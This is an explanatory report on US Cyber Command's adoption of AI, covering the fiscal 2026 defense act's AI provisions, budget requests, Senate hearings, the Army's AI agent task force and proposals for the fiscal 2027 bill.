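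The Senate committee wanted to freeze the Cyber Command commander's responsibilities, authorities and command structure as they stood on June 1, 2025. According to The Record's *Trump signs defense bill allocating millions for Cyber Command*, Section 1508 of the final law instead prohibits spending to "reduce or diminish" them, which effectively preserves the commander's dual-hat role as head of the NSA. Under that wording, the Department could still give the commander more authority, including over AI.

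A sandbox is an isolated computing environment where developers can test AI without risk to a live network. Section 1534 is not specific to cyber forces, but they have a use for sandboxes because a faulty tool could interrupt the network it is supposed to protect. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organization, lists the sandboxes and the procurement rules among the act's notable provisions on AI.

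The act also contains provisions that correspond to Rosen's and Mitre's concerns, though the hearing may not have been the reason for them. Section 1533 requires a team to develop a framework for assessing AI models across the Department, including performance standards and testing procedures. Section 1535 creates an AI Futures Steering Committee to shape the Department's strategy for advanced AI. A corresponding section in the Senate bill was titled "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee."

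### Section 1542 and the first roadmap's milestones

Section 1542 is the most important part of the fiscal 2026 act for Cyber Command's AI work. The fiscal 2023 act, which also mandated the AI roadmap, requires yearly assessments and reports on how the assignment of budget control to Cyber Command is working. Section 1542 requires that review to also cover the command's investments in AI and whether they fit the milestones of the roadmap for adopting AI in cyber operations.

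The Senate version referred only to "defined roadmap milestones" and the Department's use cases for AI. Those milestones could have come from the proposed industry roadmap as well as the one Cyber Command finished in 2023. The final section, as the Congressional Research Service describes it, refers to the "roadmap and implementation plan," the document Congress ordered in 2022. The Senate committee also proposed extending the yearly reports from 2028 to 2030 and adding a briefing. The Research Service's summary does not mention either change, so they may not have become law.

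As a hypothetical example, the roadmap might call for every defensive team to have an AI detection tool by the end of 2027, while the budget covers only a third of the teams. A list of AI projects would show the tool as funded, but comparing the budget with the milestone would reveal the shortfall. The review could also find spending on a fashionable project that serves no part of the plan. Either finding would give the committees something specific to ask about at the next hearing, or a reason to change the amount they authorize.

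According to DefenseScoop, Cyber Command had already moved money from its operations and maintenance budget into research for fiscal 2026 to create a project that would advance the roadmap. The project is meant to set common data standards and label data to match, so that developers can use it in AI. With the new review, Congress can ask which milestones the project serves and whether the money is enough to reach them.

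Spending in line with a plan does not show that the tools work, and neither do the adoption metrics in the 2022 mandate. The review is also tied to a document finished in September 2023, more than a year before DeepSeek's release. If the command had since found a better approach, its spending might depart from the plan for a good reason. Reviewers could more easily distinguish a sensible change of plan from neglect if the command updated the milestones and told Congress what it had changed.

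The review may also miss AI that other organizations pay for, because it mainly covers Cyber Command's control over its own budget. The military services and the NSA run their own AI projects. Army Cyber Command, for instance, developed Panoptic Junction. Still, the committees now have a recurring check on the first roadmap, which the 2022 mandate did not provide.

### Securing AI and training the people who use it

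Section 1512 requires a Department-wide policy on the security and governance of AI and machine learning systems. The policy must address data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from), jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions), counterfeit parts and unauthorized access. Cyber forces face these threats both when they defend other people's AI and when they use their own, such as the language models in their hunt forward kits.

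Section 1513 covers physical and cybersecurity requirements for the AI that the Department buys. These conflict somewhat with the faster buying that Ferris wanted, since a small company may struggle with new security paperwork. Some delay is probably worth accepting for software that will run inside a military network. The act also bans the Department from using DeepSeek, but the secretary may grant waivers for purposes such as research and evaluation. Cyber forces may need a waiver to study the model, which Rounds had cited as a warning.

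The training requirement in Section 1515 is more modest. It gives the Department one year, until December 18, 2026, to add material on the security problems AI creates to its cybersecurity training for troops and civilian employees, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1515*. The House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary* describes this as adding AI content to mandatory training. A general course could teach staff to recognize a faked voice or keep sensitive data out of a chatbot, but it is unlikely to teach a Cyber Mission Force operator how to test a detection model or judge its mistakes.

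A separate provision on hiring may do more to ease that shortage. Akin's *Cyber Protections Set to Advance in Must-Pass Defense Legislation*, a law firm's summary of the negotiated bill, reports that section 1113 expands the Department's special personnel system for civilian cyber staff. The system will include positions that support Cyber Command and up to 500 other highly skilled positions, with pay of up to one and a half times a cabinet secretary's salary. That could help the command compete with AI companies for specialists, unless a hiring freeze like the one Hartman described delays their hiring.

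## 2026: larger budgets, AI agents and the next defense bill

Cyber Command requested $5 million for a new AI project for fiscal 2026 and $138 million for fiscal 2027, according to *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role* (Matishak, 2026). In late November 2026, Congress had still not settled the fiscal 2027 appropriations, so the command could not yet count on the larger sum.

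### What the money would buy

DefenseScoop's *Cyber Command creates new AI program in fiscal 2026 budget* reports that the command planned to spend $1.3 billion on research and development that year. The first request for the AI project was about 0.4 percent of that. A $138 million project would have been nearly 11 percent of the same total, though the total for fiscal 2027 may well be different. General Joshua Rudd, who now heads both Cyber Command and the NSA, gave a broader figure in *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (2026). He said the command had budget control over nearly $4 billion, and $138 million is about 3.5 percent of that.

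The steep rise partly reflects the low starting point. The command was already running AI pilots before it created the project, and it paid for the first year by moving operating funds into research. Some of the $138 million may likewise cover work that was previously funded under other headings, so the increase in AI work could be much smaller than 27-fold.

For fiscal 2026 the command planned to spend the $5 million on the Cyber National Mission Force's 90-day pilots, to find ways to detect threats, analyze data automatically and make better decisions. The wider project would also fund the infrastructure to run commercial AI. The command's Cyber Immersion Laboratory would test the tools, and third parties would assess how well they work in operations. Those outside assessments are probably the most useful part of the plan, because nearly all the public evidence on the command's AI so far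 comes from its own officials.

The command sorts its uses of AI into five categories, according to DefenseScoop:

- finding software flaws and ways to exploit them
- securing networks, watching them and displaying what happens on them
- building models and making predictions from data
- work on "persona and identity"
- transport and other infrastructure

The first category could serve offense or defense, since a program that finds flaws in the military's own software can also find them in an adversary's. "Persona and identity" is harder to interpret. It might mean spotting stolen accounts or creating false identities for operators to use online. The fiscal 2027 budget justification, as Matishak quotes it, makes the less contentious argument that operators need AI to get through large amounts of data and respond to threats faster than people could alone.

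### Requests and actual money

Both figures are requests. The $50 million increase for AI in the fiscal 2023 act was an authorization under a different budget line, so the three sums do not show a trend. In April 2026 Rudd thanked Congress for a "significant and strategic investment" in the command's AI, without giving an amount. $5 million is small for an investment described that way. Congress may have provided more than the command requested, or Rudd may have been counting money elsewhere in the budget.

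Six weeks after fiscal 2027 began on October 1, 2026, the defense spending bill was still a committee draft, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026). The accompanying *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends a total of about $1.07 trillion. But Senator Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the defense appropriations subcommittee, expected the final total to be closer to $1 trillion (Beinart, *Coons*, 2026).

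When Congress hasn't passed appropriations by the start of a fiscal year, it usually passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that generally holds programs at the previous year's level. The military spent all of fiscal 2025 under one for the first time. Another full-year resolution would be especially bad for this project because almost all of the $138 million is an increase.

### What Cyber Command told the Senate

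On January 28, 2026, Rounds held a subcommittee hearing on CYBERCOM 2.0, the Department's new model for recruiting, training and keeping its cyber forces. Congress had ordered the plan in section 1533 of the fiscal 2023 act, which also required the AI roadmap. Katherine Sutton, the assistant secretary for cyber policy, told senators that the plan had 97 tasks. Sutton used to work for the Senate, and Rounds thanked her for supplying much of the legal language the Department now operates under.

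The plan creates three organizations, one each for talent management, advanced training and innovation. Hartman, still acting commander at the time, said they would be "AI by birth," with AI built into their planning and daily work from the start. The Senate Armed Services Committee's hearing transcript, *To Receive Testimony on the Department's Cyber Force Generation Plan* (2026), then records his strongest public claim about adoption: "we are no longer piloting AI for learning." He said the command was using AI to detect threats, help plan operations and choose targets, and "prioritize and automate defensive actions across large networks."

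This goes further than Hartman's testimony of April 2025, when the command's AI assistants for its wider workforce were not yet in use. But he gave no numbers in his opening statement and did not say whether a person still approves each automated action.

Three months later, in his posture statement, Rudd described "a growing series of pilot projects, many of which are having operational impacts today." The two accounts are compatible, since some tools can be in daily use while others are still on trial. But Hartman had used nearly the same words a year earlier, which is a little discouraging given how much the technology changed in that year. Neither man gave results for the pilots announced in 2024.

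Rudd said that "some" of the command's AI work came under the five-year roadmap, and he listed the same three aims Haugh had listed in 2024. The roadmap was about halfway through its term, but Rudd did not mention any milestone it had met or missed. He also did not mention the review of AI spending that section 1542 requires. That section was only four months old, so the first review may not have been due, and Congress could receive it without publishing it.

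Another sign of delay in his statement is that the military services were still managing programs in the Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture more than three years into the five that Congress had allowed for moving them. The Department was still working to give the command the authority to decide when those programs may advance from one stage of development to the next. Until the command has that authority, it can set common standards for the systems its AI depends on, but it does not fully control them.

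### People, training and China

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York doubted that CYBERCOM 2.0 was a transformation. She said much of it looked like "tinkering" with powers the command had held since 2017. Hartman replied that the command could not enforce its standards on the services because it had not controlled the money until 2024.

Gillibrand also objected that the advanced training center would not be fully operational until the third quarter of fiscal 2031. Sutton said that date applied to the whole force and the whole curriculum, and that the center would buy good courses from industry and universities sooner. This is a sensible approach for AI, because a course that the military spent two years writing would be out of date by the time it was first taught. Gillibrand replied that the people the command wants already earn $400,000 or $600,000 a year elsewhere, and that no course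 would change that.

Section 1515 sets a deadline of December 18, 2026 for adding AI to cybersecurity training. *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a month before that deadline, a senior Department official described AI as a "fundamental requirement" in the training of cybersecurity staff.

At the January hearing, Senator Gillibrand raised a question relevant to the 2022 order for a comparison between American and foreign AI. She cited a report that China had approved imports of H200 chips, which are advanced AI processors, by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, and asked how the chips would affect China's ability to attack American military systems and infrastructure. Hartman, the acting commander, said he had not studied the question and would get back to her. The news was recent, and a classified assessment may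 cover the issue in general, but he could not publicly address a major factor in any comparison of the two countries' AI, the supply of computing power.

### A chief AI officer and scattered projects

Cyber Command created the post of chief AI officer in 2025 and gave it first to Brigadier General Reid Novotny. By January 2026 Hartman had the officer reporting directly to him, so that decisions on data and AI would not compete with other matters at lower levels of the command. In September Novotny was replaced by Ronzelle Green, who had led research and development at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite imagery. Green is also a rear admiral in the Coast Guard Reserve.

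Current and former officials told Matishak that they could not tell where the command's AI work was centered. "Everyone is doing their own 'home brew' thing," said one official who was not authorized to speak publicly. Other officials wanted Green to pull the projects together.

These complaints are anonymous and may come from people who want more control for their own office. But they fit the command's structure, with a task force in the Cyber National Mission Force, a chief AI officer at headquarters and separate projects in the services. Some decentralization is useful while people are experimenting, because those who face a problem are often the best placed to try a tool on it. It becomes a problem when two teams test the same product without sharing what they learn. The 2022 order required the roadmap to assign responsibilities and set up a formal record of lessons, which should have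 prevented much of this duplication.

### The cyber strategy and the industry plan

The Department's last cyber strategy dates from 2023. Sutton told Congress in April 2026 that the Department was preparing a new one, and The Record reported that she expected to finish it that summer. In June she said it would give "a very clear and specific vision" for AI in the cyber forces and for a "new operational partnership" with industry, according to Breaking Defense (2026). On September 2, *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the strategy was nearly ready and would stress offensive operations as well as AI.

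The strategy does not appear to have been published. At a conference on September 22, Sutton called for "an AI-first organization," but *Pentagon cyber chief* (Otto, 2026), which reports her remarks, does not mention a published strategy. She also warned about data poisoning and weakened guardrails. She said the builders of the internet had moved fast and left security for later, and that the Department would have to think differently about AI. Her warning is in tension with the push for faster adoption, and a useful strategy would need to specify whether speed or security takes priority when a promising tool has not passed its security tests.

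Cyber Command has not announced an industry collaboration roadmap since Congress dropped the proposal for one, but it has gone ahead with parts of the proposal. The innovation center in CYBERCOM 2.0 is to be the "central point of collaboration" for companies, universities and government, which settles the question in Rounds's proposal of whether to create a new center. Rudd also described UNDERADVISEMENT, a voluntary program in which more than a hundred companies exchange threat information with the command, and research agreements that the command can sign because it has federal laboratory status. None of these efforts is specific to AI, and they don't include the yearly briefings Rounds wanted, so Congress will have to request updates.

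### Army Cyber Command's agents

The most detailed public account of AI in the cyber forces in 2026 again comes from the Army. In April, Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington, about a dozen soldiers and civilians under a colonel, to build AI agents. The first agents took on a few roles, including data engineer and exploitation analyst. Cyber Protection Teams defend military networks, and by October the task force had "mapped out" a complete one made up of agents, according to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026).

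Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command, said the task force builds and trains an agent, then has it work in a sandbox while people watch. Over time the agent moves onto the Army's part of the Defense Department's network. Human operators check its work and retrain it before they and the agent go on to the next task. Eubank compared the agents to new human operators, who may do only basic work at first, and said the command would reduce the guardrails as the agents learned.

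In a hypothetical case, an agent might start by reading logs and summarizing them. After some months of good summaries, it might be allowed to rank alerts, and later to lock suspicious accounts without asking. Each step saves more time but makes a mistake more harmful. Eubank did not say what an agent must achieve before the command loosens its limits, which is the most important detail. A human recruit who reads logs well has usually shown some judgment that carries over to harder work, but it is much less clear that this is true of an AI agent.

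Eubank said none of the agents had "strayed" so far. That is encouraging but limited evidence, because the agents are new, their tasks are narrow and the statement is his own. He gave no figures for intrusions found, false alarms or hours saved. The team of agents is still only planned, and a map of its roles does not show that the agents can work together on a live network, where one agent may use another's mistaken output as evidence.

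The Army is buying agents as well as building them. Its Project Griffin, meant to produce a set of agents for network defense, drew more than 100 submissions from industry. The Army narrowed the field to ten companies and then to two, which it planned to name in mid-October. Task Force Lexington is sharing its tools with the Department of Defense Cyber Defense Command, the part of Cyber Command that runs and protects the Department's networks, so the work may spread beyond the Army.

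### Proposals for fiscal 2027

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its fiscal 2027 bill, S. 4784, in June 2026. Rounds welcomed it, but the first benefits he listed were construction money for the South Dakota National Guard and funds for the B-21 bomber, according to Ripon Advance's *Rounds cheers committee passage of 2027 NDAA* (2026).

According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarizes legislation, the bill would require a department-wide forecast of demand for AI, with briefings to Congress starting September 15, 2027, and then each year with the budget. The forecast could complement the section 1542 review of current spending. The bill also deals with machine-readable security guidance, which software could presumably use to check a system far faster than a person with a manual.

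Other proposals reported for the fiscal 2027 act would do more to change who controls cyber operations, including one to create an under secretary for cyber, information and networks. Sutton's office now reports to the under secretary for policy. When Rounds asked in January how the office should mature, she defended that arrangement, saying it brings her into every policy discussion. An under secretary for cyber would have more rank and could settle disputes that now involve several offices, but might work less closely with the people who plan wars.

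The reported proposals also include lighter security approvals for AI and software firms, which would please companies like those that testified in 2025. Other proposed rules cover human judgment. Neither the 2022 order nor the 2025 industry proposal addressed human supervision, so these rules would fill a gap if they reach cyber operations. However, rules written with missiles in mind might not apply to a program that corrupts a database. To reduce delay, the House reportedly prefers a framework for deploying AI models rapidly. This would matter more after the Department has chosen a model, while easier approvals would help a company become a supplier in the first place.

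### Contractors and access operations

The most contentious idea is a reported pilot that would let contractors conduct access operations (getting into a target's systems) under Cyber Command. As reported, the pilot would change who does the work and does not depend on AI.

The first argument for using contractors is that the military has too few cyber forces. Sutton said in September that demand for cyber operations "far exceeds the supply we have," and Brigadier General Ryan Messer of the Joint Staff told the January hearing that the military has to accept risks in some areas because of the size of the force. Contractors can pay the salaries Gillibrand described. They could also start using new AI tools without waiting for the Department to buy them and train its own people.

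One objection is that breaking into a foreign network is an act of the state, so the United States would have to answer for a contractor's mistake as if a soldier had made it. A company that found a flaw in widely used software would also have a reason to keep it secret for the next contract, even if that left its other customers exposed. Cyber Command would need skilled people to supervise the work, and it is short of them. If the contractor used AI agents, the command would supervise those agents only indirectly, through the company.

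The pilot makes sense only if one experienced officer can properly oversee several contractor teams. That is plausible for preparatory work such as mapping a network, but rather doubtful for entering it, when a bad decision can expose the operation or damage the wrong system. A cautious pilot would start with preparatory work and publish at least the number of operations and incidents.

### Where the bill stands

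Senate Democrats blocked the defense bill from advancing on July 14, 2026, to protest the administration's handling of the war with Iran (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*). The House passed its own version that month by 216 to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). On October 15, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House's bill with the Senate committee's, which implies that the full Senate had not passed one.

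No final act appears to have followed by December 5. That would not be late by recent standards, since negotiators released the fiscal 2023 text on December 6 and the fiscal 2026 text on December 8. They also skipped a formal conference for fiscal 2022 and 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service. If they work the same way this year, most members will have only days to find out what happened to the contractor pilot before they vote on the bill.
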